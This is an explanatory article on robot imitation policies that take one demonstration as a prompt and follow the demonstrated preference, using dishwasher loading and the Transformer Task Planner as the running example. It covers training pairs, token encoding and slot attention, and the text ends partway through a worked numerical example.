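# Imitation policies that follow a new preference from one demonstration, without fine-tuning

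## What does it mean to imitate a preference from a prompt?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or other agent learns to act from recordings of an expert at work. Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to its next action. In the work described here, the policy is a neural network. Some policies also take as input a single recording of a person doing the job. The policy should then do the job that person's way in a scene that the recording does not show, without further training.

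The usual example is loading a dishwasher, which Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) simulated in *Transformers are Adaptable Task Planners*. At each step the robot observes the dishes on the counter and the state of two racks, then picks something up and puts it somewhere; pulling out a rack counts as the same type of action. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of these states and the action the expert took in each. Some actions are forced, because a rack must be pulled out before a plate can go in it, and others are habit. Jain's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Lowering barriers to human-robot communication*, lists three such habits. One person fills the top rack first, with cups, glasses and small bowls in that order, and then the bottom rack, beginning with the big plates. Another puts everything in the same places but starts with the bottom rack. A third also starts with the bottom rack, beginning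 with the big bowls, and puts the small plates in the top rack. The first two people end up with identically loaded dishwashers, so only the order of their actions distinguishes them.

### Goal and preference

All three people reach the same goal, a loaded dishwasher, but they differ in preference, a consistent way of doing a task that leaves its goal unchanged. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personalised robot manipulation, similarly defines a preference as a constraint on how a robot reaches a goal. It sorts preferences by the part of the execution they constrain, using the example of a robot that has to put a mug on a table.

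- A motion preference constrains the path or the speed, for instance by keeping the arm and the mug away from one area of the table.
- A skill preference changes how the robot carries out one step, such as setting the mug down with its handle facing outward.
- A user profile is background knowledge that guides the choice of object or place. For someone who likes to protect table surfaces, the robot should choose a coaster.

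Loading a dishwasher can involve all of these kinds of preference. Carrying glasses slowly would be a motion preference, and gripping mugs by the handle would be a skill preference. Rack order fits best at the user-profile level, where the robot chooses its next sub-task, although Li and colleagues' examples of that level involve choosing objects and places, not order.

The wording of a goal determines what counts as a preference. If the instruction is "Load the dishwasher", putting the cups on top is a preference, but if it is "Put the cups on top and the plates below", the same placement is part of the goal. Li and colleagues had this problem with their user-profile tasks, so they made the instructions more abstract until one instruction covered runs with and without the preference. In any experiment in this field, defining the goal as an exact final arrangement moves part of the preference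 into the task. Their benchmark also states every preference in words and leaves out inference from demonstrations, so it is useful here for its vocabulary but not as a test of prompting.

### Why pooled demonstrations are not enough

The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as supervised learning. The network receives a state from a demonstration and predicts an action, and training adjusts the weights to make the expert's recorded action more probable. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over all recorded pairs of state $s$ and action $a$, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to that action in that state. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) observes that cloning methods often assume a single expert with a single way of doing a single task, whereas ordinarily collected data mix several ways of behaving.

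Suppose that half of the demonstrations come from people who start with the top rack and half from people who start with the bottom. Both groups begin in the same state, with the racks closed and the dishes on the counter, so that state has two correct labels. If the policy gives probability $q$ to the top rack, its average loss in that state is $-\tfrac12 \log q - \tfrac12 \log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = \tfrac12$. More data of the same kind will not change this minimum. Even a network that fits the data as well as possible will use the wrong order for each person in about half of the runs. Always taking the most likely action does not solve the problem, because with a 60/40 split the robot would use the majority's order for everyone.

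*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gives the general formula. Data from several policies $\beta_j$ look like data from one mixture policy,

$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_j \beta_j(a \mid s)\, p(\beta_j \mid s),$$

where $p(\beta_j \mid s)$ is the share of the recordings of state $s$ that policy $j$ supplied. This share depends on the state, which limits the damage. Once a few cups stand in the top rack and the bottom rack is empty, only the top-first people have recordings of that state, and a cloned policy will carry on as they did. The coin toss happens where habits diverge and the scene holds no clue to which habit somebody wants. A household may have several such points, though. If a large crowd splits evenly and independently on three of them, a cloned policy matches a given person on all three in one run out of eight.

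With continuous actions, a policy can do worse than choosing between preferences at random. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, note that a policy trained with squared error returns the mean of the valid actions, which is typically not a valid action itself. A gripper that should go to one of two racks would aim at the gap between them. Models that represent a whole distribution over actions can avoid this averaging, and *Behavior Transformers* reports covering the major modes in its training data. But a policy that can go to either rack still has no information about which one this user wants. Datres and colleagues also found little of this ambiguity in standard robot simulation benchmarks, where plain regression stays competitive, so a good score there reveals little about how a method performs when people disagree.

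Pooling demonstrations can reduce a policy's quality as well as its fidelity. In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) consider two expert drivers, one who values speed and one who values safety. A policy cloned from both experts drives fast in some states and cautiously in others, without optimising any coherent trade-off between speed and safety. They prove that in some environments, cloning pooled experts yields a policy that another policy beats on every objective by at least $\frac{1}{3(1-\gamma)}$, even with unlimited data. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total can't exceed $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, and the gap is at least a third of that maximum.

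That worst case concerns how good the policy is, not whose habits it follows. A dishwasher loaded in either order comes out equally full, so a policy that picks the order at random can fill it just as well but still go against the preference of half its users. The measured loss from pooling demonstrations can also be modest. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) found that, on a task called Square with a 25-second limit, a dataset drawn half from better and half from worse robot operators required 13% more demonstrations than the two groups' separate values predicted. The excess was 9% on another task. Those operators differed in skill, not preference, so the figures apply to the dishwasher only by analogy.

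Training a separate policy for each person would remove the conflict, but it would waste data, because people agree about most of the job, such as pulling a rack out before loading it. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' algorithm finds the states in which experts acted differently, keeps each expert's data separate there, and pools the rest. The data needed from each person therefore grows with the number of disputed states, not the total number of states. But the algorithm returns one policy for each expert in the training set, so someone new to the house has no policy until somebody collects more data and trains again.

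### What the prompt adds

A prompt is a demonstration that the policy receives as input at test time. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, d)$, where $d$ is the demonstration, and the closed dishwasher now has one correct label instead of two. If the demonstration begins with the top rack, the correct action is to pull out the top rack. In the mixture formula, the prompt raises the weight on the person who recorded it above one half.

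The situation is the scene in which the policy must now act. It has different dishes in different places, and more may arrive while the robot is working, so the policy cannot replay the recorded actions. As Jain puts it in the thesis, the policy has to infer the preference from the prompt and then apply it. The recording does not mark which actions were habit, which the dishwasher required, and which depended only on where a cup was. The policy has to learn to distinguish these in training, where it can learn that every demonstrator opens a rack before filling it, but that the order of the racks varies from person to person.

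When a person's habits appear in the training data, the policy only has to recognize them from the prompt and select the matching component of the mixture. No component matches a newcomer with different habits, so the policy has to put together a behaviour that it never saw as a whole in training. It is much harder to tell whether policies can do this.

The usual alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which trains the weights further, by gradient updates, on data for the new task or preference. Prompting works in-context, changing only the input, as when a large language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* that a demonstration helps most when language doesn't specify how to do a task. For example, they say a preferred way to fold laundry is easier to show than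 to describe.

Prompting a policy with a demonstration predates the method's use for preferences. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) writes the policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, d)$, where $o$ is an observation, $d$ is a demonstration and $\theta$ are the weights. The network receives one demonstration as the prompt and is trained to predict the actions in another demonstration of the same task. In the paper's simplest example, a point-sized robot must reach one of several coloured landmarks, and only the demonstration shows which one.

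In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm stacked between two and ten blocks into towers. There were 140 training tasks, with 1,000 recordings each, and 43 test tasks with layouts absent from training. For each task, Duan and colleagues ran the policy from 100 starting configurations, each with a previously unseen demonstration. On short tasks it almost always succeeded, whether it received the whole demonstration or only the final state. On tasks with more stacking steps, it did better with the whole demonstration. The researchers suggest that a policy given only the final state may have difficulty determining which block to stack first.

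This is good evidence that a network can infer a new task from one demonstration, but it doesn't show that a network can infer a preference, because the final layout completely identified each task. Building the same towers in a different order counted as the same task, and the success rate didn't measure whether the robot followed the order it was shown. In the dishwasher example, order can be the only difference between two people's preferences.

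### What "unseen" and "zero-shot" can mean

Papers in this field often report success on something "unseen", and the word covers quite different tests.

| New at test time | In the dishwasher | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The same dishes stand elsewhere on the counter | Task, preference and number of dishes |
| Object count | Nine dishes go in each rack, where training had six or seven | Task and preference |
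| Task | The robot has to clear the table instead | The preference, if it applies at all |
| Preference | The user loads in an order that no training demonstration shows | Task |

A policy that follows new preferences fairly well may do worse with new numbers of objects. The Transformer Task Planner, which Jain and colleagues trained on dishwasher loading, scored 0.54 out of 1 for packing under unseen preferences but only 0.34 with unseen numbers of objects. Another policy might show the opposite pattern, handling any number of plates but always loading the dishwasher in the order most common in training.

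The distance from the training data also varies within a row. *Towards More Generalizable One-shot Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) distinguishes an unseen variation of a trained task, such as a new pairing of object and bin, from a task that was absent from training. Both change the goal, so neither tests preference. Preferences can differ from the training data by similar degrees. A new order for familiar dishes and racks recombines known parts, while wanting all handles to face left may be a kind of preference that never varied in the training data. Li and colleagues use "preference-level generalization" for a test that changes the task and the layout but keeps the trained preference, so the phrase can mislead.

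The labels for the method also vary. Jain and colleagues call their setting "zero-shot" because no weights change at test time, although the policy does receive one demonstration. Duan and colleagues call the same setting "one-shot" because they count the demonstration. *Scalable Multi-Task Imitation Learning with Autonomous Improvement* (2020) also uses "one-shot" for adapting to a new task from a single demonstration. Li and colleagues use "zero-shot" for a policy that has had no training on preferences and gets its instruction in words, without a demonstration. Jain and colleagues also say that their planner transfers "zero-shot" to a real robot arm, meaning that they trained it in simulation and moved it over without retraining. Readers can tell what a given result means if they know whether any weights changed after the new preference appeared and what the policy received as a sign of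 that preference.

### From block towers to in-context robot policies

After the block-stacking work of 2017, researchers turned to people's habits. *My House, My Rules*, by Kapelyukh and Johns, learned tidying preferences, but according to Jain and colleagues it used only the final arrangement of objects and ignored the order of actions. In 2022 the Prompt Decision Transformer put a stretch of recorded trajectory and the current run through one sequence model. The Transformer Task Planner of the same year used separate parts for the prompt and the situation, and Jain and colleagues believed it was the first learned task planner to encode the order of actions in a preference inferred from a demonstration. More recent systems control the robot's movements more directly. According to Patel and colleagues, the 2025 policy ICRT took raw robot recordings as prompts after training on 1,098 trajectories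 across 29 tasks, and in 2026 the companies Generalist and Skild AI reported similar prompting. Patel and colleagues' own Behavior Prompting Policy is another system of this kind. They give a preferred fold as an example, but their tests use new tasks: new drawings, new pairings of a bowl with a destination, and new chains of two familiar steps.

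## How is a policy trained to read one demonstration and act in another scene?

Each training example for a prompted policy needs a demonstration as the prompt, a state from another session, and the action that a demonstrator with the same preference took in that state. Ordinary recordings can supply all three if somebody knows which ones show the same preference. In 2017, Duan and colleagues paired block-stacking demonstrations of the same task. Jain and colleagues later applied this pairing to preferences in the Transformer Task Planner and split the policy into two halves to suit it.

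One half of the policy, the prompt encoder $\psi$, turns a whole demonstration $\tau$ into a preference embedding $\gamma = \psi(\tau)$, a fixed number of vectors. The other half, the situation decoder $\pi$, takes $\gamma$ and the current state $S$ and chooses which visible object to pick up and which of the possible places for that type of object to put it in. The prompt includes the demonstration's states but not its actions, so the encoder has to infer what the demonstrator did from the differences between successive states.

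### One training step

Let $D_m$ be the set of training demonstrations that show preference $m$. In simplified form, with one example at a time, training repeats these steps:

```
m      <- a training preference, chosen at random
tau    <- a demonstration from D_m, without its actions      (prompt)
(S, a) <- a state and the expert's action in it,
          from any demonstration in D_m                      (situation)
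gamma  <- psi(tau)
p      <- pi(S, gamma)         (a probability for each candidate)
loss   <- -log p[a]
change the weights of psi and pi to lower the loss
```

As a single objective, this is

$$\min_{\psi,\,\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{m,\;\tau \sim D_m,\;(S,a)\sim D_m}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(a,\; \pi(S, \psi(\tau))\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, the same loss as in behaviour cloning. Only the prompt is new.

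The encoder learns what to put in $\gamma$ by training together with the decoder. The decoder's errors pass back through $\gamma$ into the encoder, which learns to keep whatever helps predict actions in other sessions of the same preference. The label $m$ only determines which recordings are grouped together. Neither the encoder nor the decoder receives it as an input, so at test time the policy can use a demonstration from someone who has no label.

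The prompt lowers the loss more in some states than in others. When the dishwasher is closed and the training sessions are split evenly between the two racks, the prompt can lower the average loss from $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to nearly zero. When every demonstrator would do the same thing, or when the half-loaded racks already show what to do next, the prompt lowers the loss little or not at all. Most of the training signal for using the prompt therefore comes from a minority of decisions, such as which rack to load first or which type of dish to load next when one type runs out.

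Training also computes the loss only in states that the expert reached, so the policy gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. It will have to do that in a rollout, a full run in which its earlier actions affect the states it faces later.

### Why the scene has to change

If the prompt and the situation always came from the same session, the policy could lower its loss most easily by finding the current state in the prompt and copying the next move. As Jain notes in the thesis, this rule fails when the paired sessions have different sets of dishes. For example, the prompt may show two cups and then a glass while the situation has four cups, so repeating the third step would move a glass too early, whereas "cups before glasses" gives the right answer in both sessions.

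In the simulator, each session starts with an empty dishwasher and random dishes on the counter. After the expert loads these and closes both racks, more dishes arrive one at a time, and the expert has to reopen a rack or, if there is no room, put the dish in the sink. Which dishes arrive late, and when, varies between sessions, so a list of moves recorded in one session soon stops matching the scene in another.

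The pairs determine which features of the prompt the policy learns to follow. A feature helps predict the action if both sessions in a pair share it and sessions with other preferences lack it. Training gives the policy no reason to follow a feature that varies at random within pairs. Features that never vary remain untested. Every simulated session takes place in the same kitchen with the same seven types of dish. Every training session also allows six or seven objects in each rack, so a policy could learn roughly when to switch racks by counting steps and still do well on these data.

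Because the training kitchen was fixed, Jain and colleagues had to convert measured positions into the simulator's coordinates when they moved the policy to a real robot arm. They also replaced the size of each real dish with the size of the nearest simulated one. The training pairs contained no such differences for the policy to learn to ignore.

### Pairing a demonstration with itself

In some training examples, the prompt and the current state come from the same scene. In the 2022 paper, a sampled demonstration serves as the prompt for all the state-action pairs of its preference, including its own. Copying works for its own pairs, because the prompt contains the current state and the one that followed it. With $K$ demonstrations per preference, these make up $1/K$ of the pairs, or 1% with 100 demonstrations, which is probably too few to do much harm. A rule that infers the preference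 will get most of these examples right anyway, and at test time a look-up rule would find no matching state in the prompt.

Pairing a demonstration with itself would matter more in a smaller dataset. Patel and colleagues trained their Behavior Prompting Policy on 2,000 simulated drawings with five demonstrations each, where such pairs would make up a fifth of the examples. They avoid this by using one demonstration as the prompt and taking the training batch from other demonstrations of the same task. The policy learns from the action loss which moments in the two recordings correspond, so nobody has to mark them.

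Random pairing can also produce examples whose prompt lacks information the policy needs. Jain and colleagues give the example of a prompt session with no large plates, which doesn't show where they belong in the loading order. If a rack takes four types of dish and the simulator picks seven dishes uniformly at random, about half of the sessions will lack at least one type. When the preference comes from the training set, the rest of the prompt may be enough to identify it, so the policy can fill the gap from memory. It has no memory of a new preference and may well fall back on a habit from training. Jain and colleagues suggest making sure the prompt is complete or supplying several prompts.

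### Two million samples, seven preferences

Pairing sessions produces many training samples from a small collection of recordings. The appendix of the 2022 paper reports 100 sessions for each of seven training preferences. Any session can be the prompt for any session of the same preference, including itself, which gives $100 \times 100 \times 7 = 70{,}000$ pairs. At about 30 steps per session, that comes to 2.1 million training samples.

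However, the same paper's introduction gives 80 training demonstrations per preference, and the experiments hold out ten sessions of each training preference for testing. The count of 100 therefore seems to include sessions the policy did not train on. The table shows the calculation for both counts.

| | 100 per preference | 80 per preference |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 700 | 560 |
| Recorded expert actions, at 30 steps each | 21,000 | 16,800 |
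| Prompt-situation pairs | 70,000 | 44,800 |
| Pairs of a recording with itself | 700 | 560 |
| Training samples | 2,100,000 | 1,344,000 |
| Preferences | 7 | 7 |

The last row matters more than the difference between 2.1 and 1.34 million. Each recorded action appears 80 or 100 times, each time with a different prompt and the same correct answer. This repetition teaches the encoder that many different-looking sessions express one preference, but it adds no new preferences. Jain and colleagues count $2 \times 7!$, or 10,080, possible preferences in their setting, from two choices of first rack and the possible orders of seven types of dish. The training set contains seven of them, less than 0.1%.

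The number of pairs is a misleading measure of variety. If $N$ recordings are spread evenly over $M$ preferences, there are $N^2/M$ pairs. With 700 recordings, seven preferences give 70,000 pairs, 70 preferences give 7,000, and 350 preferences with two recordings each give 1,400. The last collection has one-fiftieth as many pairs as the first, but a policy trained on it would learn from fifty times as many ways of loading a dishwasher as the planner did.

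### Where do the preference labels come from?

This pairing requires $D_m$, so every training demonstration needs a label identifying whose preference it shows. Jain and colleagues assume that the expert who recorded the demonstration provides this label. In their simulator, the expert is a script that loads the dishwasher according to a given preference, so the label takes no extra work and is always correct.

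With real people, the obvious substitute for a preference label is the demonstrator's name. This works if each person has one stable way of doing the job. If two neighbours load their dishwashers identically but have different labels, the data lose the pairs that would match one neighbour's demonstration with the other's, but every remaining pair is still correct. It is worse when one person has two habits. If she starts with the top rack on half of her days and the bottom rack on the rest, a top-first prompt from her will be paired with a bottom-first session half of the time, so on her data the prompt no longer predicts which rack she loads first.

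Another problem with recordings from people's homes is that the policy can learn to ignore the prompt. If each person appears only in their own kitchen, the kitchen identifies the person, and the policy can learn that the blue plates go with top-first loading. The shared simulated kitchen avoids this problem. Patel and colleagues criticise some existing robot benchmarks on similar grounds, because the scene often reveals the task and makes the prompt unnecessary. To prevent this in home recordings, several people would have to load the same dishwasher, or each person would have to load several.

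Researchers can also ask for a particular way of doing the task, so that they know the label before recording starts, but this only covers differences they thought of in advance. *JEDI* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in simulation. Its policy compresses each demonstration into a few vectors. The paper uses "process" to mean the manner of doing a task, such as the order of objects or the height of a grasp. In one set of tasks, LIBERO-Order, a robot puts two objects into a container. The robot puts away each of the 25 training pairs in both orders, and the training set also includes two grasp heights for tall objects. The final state is the same in either order, so these labels concern preference in the sense used here.

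For their other tasks, Liang and colleagues derive the labels from the recordings. They divide each recording at keyframes, which are moments when the gripper opens or closes or the arm nearly stops, and represent each keyframe with features from a pretrained video model. They then use k-means clustering to group each task's recordings by similar sequences of keyframes. If even the best grouping separates the recordings poorly, they give the whole task a single label.

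Clustering needs no annotator, which makes it attractive for household data. But it groups demonstrations by whichever differences stand out most in the video features, and those may be the objects' positions rather than the person's preferences. The researchers measured whether their policy follows a demonstrated order only on LIBERO-Order, where the labels were known from how it was built, so we can't tell from those results whether clusters would be good enough to teach a policy about habits.

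### Pairing rules in later systems

Many robot datasets already sort their recordings by task, so recordings can be paired by task label. Patel and colleagues point out that this lets their policy train on existing multi-task data without any new recordings. *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization* (2022) also pairs by task. Its prompt consists of short segments from a task's demonstrations, and the policy continues from recent history in the same task. Each batch contains pairs from every training task, which steadies the gradient updates, and the loss covers the actions in both the prompt and the history. A short segment is often enough to identify a task, but it may not show a preference about the order of a whole job. For example, a few steps of someone putting plates in the bottom rack may not show whether the cups go in before or after the plates.

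Task labels have a deeper drawback when the aim is to follow preferences, and it is easiest to see in a system that learns from people. Jain, Attarian and colleagues (2024), in *Vid2Robot*, train a policy that watches a video of a human or a robot and then performs the same task with its own arm. They use three types of pair:

- Two existing robot recordings of the same task in different settings form a robot-robot pair. This type needs no new recording and makes up more than 90% of the data.
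- For a hindsight human-robot pair, one to five people carry out an instruction from the existing robot data in front of a camera placed at the robot's viewpoint.
- For a co-located pair, a person and a robot do the same task in the same workspace. The researchers presume that this is the best type, but it takes so much time and labour that it makes up only a small fraction.

The collection has about 100,000 robot videos and 10,000 human ones. The two videos in a co-located pair show the same surroundings, but the policy still can't copy the demonstration because the human video shows a hand instead of a gripper and contains no robot actions.

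Vid2Robot pairs two videos if they share an instruction, such as "open top drawer" or "place water bottle upright". The people in the hindsight videos worked at different speeds, some with the left hand and some with the right. Their speed and choice of hand have no particular relation to the paired robot recording, so training gives the policy no reason to copy them. That is sensible if the policy should recognise the task whoever performs it, but the policy would also have no reason to copy a person's preferred way of placing a bottle. Jain and colleagues mention household preferences for arranging dishes as one reason to learn from video, yet pairing by instruction can teach such a preference only if the instruction includes it.

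Liang and colleagues use a stricter rule. They always take the prompt and the situation from different episodes of the same task, with the same objects and goal. When process labels exist, the process must match too. They vary the number of demonstrations in the prompt at random from one to 16, because earlier work had found that policies trained on prompts of one fixed length do badly with longer ones. The policy therefore also practises with single demonstrations, the case that matters most here, while a prompt of several sessions can fill gaps like the missing large plates. In half of the training examples they also remove the written instruction, so the policy has only the demonstrations and the scene to work from.

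Even with this rule, a policy may learn little about preferences from the action loss alone. Liang and colleagues trained a version of their model with the same pairs and architecture but only the action loss. On LIBERO-Order, with pairs of objects unseen in training, it followed the demonstrated order in 52.2% of rollouts, close to the 50% expected by chance. The full model reached 84.1%. Its additional losses train the compressed prompt to predict the next keyframe and penalise the model if a prompt showing a different process predicts that keyframe equally well.

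One plausible reason is the same as for the dishwasher. With two objects, the order is open only until the robot commits to one of them, and after that the scene shows what remains to be done. A policy that guesses the order and does everything else well will already have a low average loss. The dishwasher offers more such decisions per session, so the result may not carry over to the Transformer Task Planner, which Jain and colleagues trained on the action loss alone. Still, the result means that correctly paired data does not prove that a policy uses its prompt.

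## How does the network turn a demonstration into a preference embedding and use it?

Suppose a dishwasher's top rack is open and empty, and a cup, a glass and a small bowl are on the counter. The Transformer Task Planner has to choose what to pick up, and its prompt is a demonstration from someone who loads cups before glasses. If the prompt came from someone who loads glasses first, the same network should choose differently in the same scene.

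The network receives a list of the visible objects with the position and size of each one, never an image. In simulation these values are exact, and on a real robot a separate perception system compiles the list from camera data. The prompt contains one such list for each step of the demonstration.

### What a token contains

A transformer is a neural network that operates on a sequence of vectors called tokens. In a language model, a token usually stands for a word or part of a word. Jain and colleagues instead use one token for each object, including the racks and the dishwasher door, and one for each location where the robot could put an object. Each token consists of 256 numbers, divided into four parts.

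| Part | What it describes | Raw numbers | Numbers in the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Position and orientation | 7 | 128 |
| Category | Dimensions of the box that just encloses the object | 3 | 64 |
| Timestep | The step at which this state occurred | 1 | 32 |
| Marker | Whether the token is an object or a possible location | 1 | 32 |

In symbols, the token for item $i$ is

$$e_i = \Phi_t(t)\,\|\,\Phi_c(c_i)\,\|\,\Phi_p(p_i)\,\|\,\Phi_r(r_i),$$

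where $\|$ means joining vectors end to end and each $\Phi$ is a function that expands the raw numbers. The timestep and the marker each use a table of learned vectors, and a small neural network handles the box dimensions. For the pose, sine and cosine waves of several frequencies replace the seven raw numbers. The slow waves can separate the counter from the racks, while the fast ones can separate neighbouring places in one rack. On held-out sessions, this encoding predicted the right type of object more often than a small network applied to the seven numbers directly.

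The category part contains only the object's size, not a name such as "cup" or "plate". Objects of similar size get similar tokens, which suits the task because they also need similar spaces in a rack. Size worked better than name labels in the same test on held-out sessions. A version with labels also did much worse in full rollouts, but Jain says in the thesis that its embedding size would need tuning, so the comparison may underrate labels. Jain also points out that size alone cannot distinguish a knife from a fork.

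The choice of attributes limits which preferences the planner can follow. The thesis mentions a user who loads dirtier bowls before cups that are easier to clean. The token does not record dirt, so the planner could at best learn "bowls before cups" from that user's demonstration. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for preferences that depend on colour or pattern. A richer prompt would not help, because the information is lost before it reaches the encoder.

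A state is a list of these tokens, followed by an ACT token, which has zeros for all its attributes and marks where the state ends. The whole prompt is

$$\tau = [S_0, \text{ACT}, S_1, \text{ACT}, \ldots, S_{T-1}, \text{ACT}, S_T].$$

According to the thesis, 6 to 20 objects are visible at a time, so a 30-step prompt has roughly 180 to 600 object tokens, not counting any possible locations.

### From the prompt to the embedding

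The prompt encoder has three stages: the instance encoder that builds the tokens, a transformer with two layers, and slot attention.

The transformer's main operation is self-attention. For every token, the network computes a weight for each of the others and adds a weighted average of their contents to the token's own vector. The planner does this with two sets of weights, or heads, in each layer. The vector for a cup in the top rack at step 5 can then reflect that a cup stood on the counter at step 4. The encoder has to compare steps in this way because the prompt leaves out the demonstrator's actions.

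Objects can be hard to match across states because some disappear from the list, as dishes do when the demonstrator closes the rack they are in. Jain explains that the timestep in each token lets the network relate earlier and later objects without a separate tracking system.

The last stage compresses the prompt into a fixed number of vectors, called slots. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues developed this method for images in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). In that setting, each slot should come to represent one object. The slots start at random values because they all go through the same calculation with the same weights, so they would stay identical if they started identical.

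Let $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ be the vectors from the transformer and $s_1, \ldots, s_K$ the slots. One iteration of slot attention computes

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)/\sqrt{D}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp\big(k(x_i)\cdot q(s_l)/\sqrt{D}\big)}, \qquad u_j = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}\,v(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}}, \qquad s_j \leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}(s_j, u_j).$$

$k$, $q$ and $v$ are learned linear maps into $D$ dimensions. $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$ that goes to slot $j$, and $u_j$ is the average of the token contents, weighted by those shares. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a small network that mixes the slot's old value with the update in learned proportions. Another small network may then adjust the result. The planner runs three iterations with 50 slots.

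For example, with three tokens and two slots, if the first slot gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of the tokens, the second gets the remaining 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The first slot's shares add up to 1.8, so its update is 50% the first token's content, 44% the second's and 6% the third's. The second slot's update has 8%, 17% and 75% of the same three tokens' content. Over the iterations, the first slot can come to represent what the first two tokens have in common, and the second slot can come to represent the third token.

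Slot attention makes the shares of each token sum to one over the slots. In ordinary attention, the weights for each slot would instead sum to one over the tokens, so all the slots could draw on the same few tokens and leave the rest unused. Locatello and colleagues describe slot attention's normalization as competition between slots and note that it stops the attention mechanism from ignoring parts of the input. Even an irrelevant token in a demonstration, such as one for a dish that never moves, must therefore be divided among the slots, though the network can still lose its content through the map $v$ or in later stages.

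### How tight is the bottleneck?

The preference embedding $\gamma$ has 50 slots, however long the demonstration is. *QASA* (2026), which proposes an adaptive number of slots for images, describes slot attention as a "set-structured bottleneck". The planner's decoder can access the prompt only through the slots, so anything they leave out cannot affect the action. The limited space should favour information useful in many sessions, such as the order of the dish types, over details such as the exact position of one cup.

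But if each of the 50 slots is as wide as a token, the embedding contains $50 \times 256 = 12{,}800$ numbers. Identifying one of the 10,080 possible preferences takes only about 13.3 bits, which would easily fit in a single slot. There are also more slots than steps in a typical session, so the encoder could keep something about every step. The thesis gives 100 slots, which makes the bottleneck even looser, and neither the thesis nor the 2022 paper compares different numbers of slots. The embedding's size therefore doesn't guarantee that it holds a general preference instead of a compressed record of one session. Any pressure to generalise has to come mostly from how training pairs different sessions.

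Jain and colleagues say that slot attention learns "semantically meaningful representations of the prompt". There is good evidence that it does something similar for images. On scenes with up to six objects, Locatello and colleagues scored how well the slots grouped pixels by object. Slot attention scored 98.8 out of 100, and a version with an ordinary network in its place scored 60.4. But these experiments used single still images, not sequences of events. Jain and colleagues do not report inspecting the planner's slots or testing the planner without slot attention, so we cannot tell from their results whether a slot represents "cups go in first", a single cup, or the moment when the demonstrator closed the top rack.

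### From the embedding to an action

The situation decoder receives the tokens of the current scene, made by the same instance encoder, with an ACT token after them. Self-attention relates the objects to each other. A cross-attention layer then brings in the prompt. If $h_i$ is the vector for scene token $i$ after self-attention, then in simplified form

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_{ij}\,W_V\gamma_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K\gamma_j)/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp\big((W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K\gamma_l)/\sqrt{d}\big)},$$

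where $\gamma_j$ is slot $j$ of the embedding, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of the vectors that the first two produce. Self-attention averages over tokens of the same scene, and cross-attention averages over the slots of the prompt.

The robot can compute $\gamma$ once and reuse it for the whole rollout, but the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ change with the scene. While the robot is filling the top rack, the decoder can draw mainly on slots with information about that rack, and later on other slots. Keeping the prompt in a separate encoder also avoids a problem Jain notes with models like the Prompt Decision Transformer, which limit the prompt's size by putting it in the same sequence as the current run.

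The ACT token has no attributes of its own, so its output vector can collect information from the scene and the prompt. The network compares this output, $\hat{x}_{\text{ACT}}$, with the original token of each item by a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\hat{x}_{\text{ACT}}\cdot e_i)}{\sum_{l}\exp(\hat{x}_{\text{ACT}}\cdot e_l)}.$$

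Training raises the probability of the expert's choice, and at test time the robot picks up the object with the highest score.

The number of possible choices can change at every step, because each new object brings its own token and needs no new output unit. The policy can't choose an object that has no token. On their project page, Jain and colleagues describe a run in which a plate toppled in front of a real robot arm and the perception system failed to detect it. The robot put away the other three dishes.

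A second pass through the same network chooses the destination. Its input contains the scene again plus a token for every location that suits the chosen type of object. Before training, Jain and colleagues compiled these locations by dropping objects into the dishwasher at random and recording where they landed. The list includes occupied locations, so the network needs the object tokens to work out which are free. The locations also overlap, and one large bowl may block several of them.

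Jain also tested a version that predicts the coordinates of the destination directly. It chose the order for picking up dishes about as well as the original but placed them much worse. In 63 rollouts, most of its errors were poses in which the dish did not fit. A plate fits in a dishwasher rack at only a few angles, so a small error can make a placement impossible. Jain suggests that predicting coordinates might suit a shelf better.

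### One decision with three objects

To make the calculation visible, the following example shrinks each token from 256 numbers to two and leaves out the tokens for the racks and the door. The numbers are invented. The tokens for the objects on the counter are

- cup: $(2, 0)$
- glass: $(1, 2)$
- small bowl: $(-1, 1)$

After self-attention, the vector at the ACT token is $(1, 1)$, whichever prompt the robot received. Cross-attention to the cups-first prompt adds $(1, -0.5)$, giving $\hat{x}_{\text{ACT}} = (2, 0.5)$. The score for the cup is $2 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 4$. With the glasses-first prompt, cross-attention adds $(-1, 1)$ instead, giving $(0, 2)$.

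| Object | Score, cups-first prompt | Probability | Score, glasses-first prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
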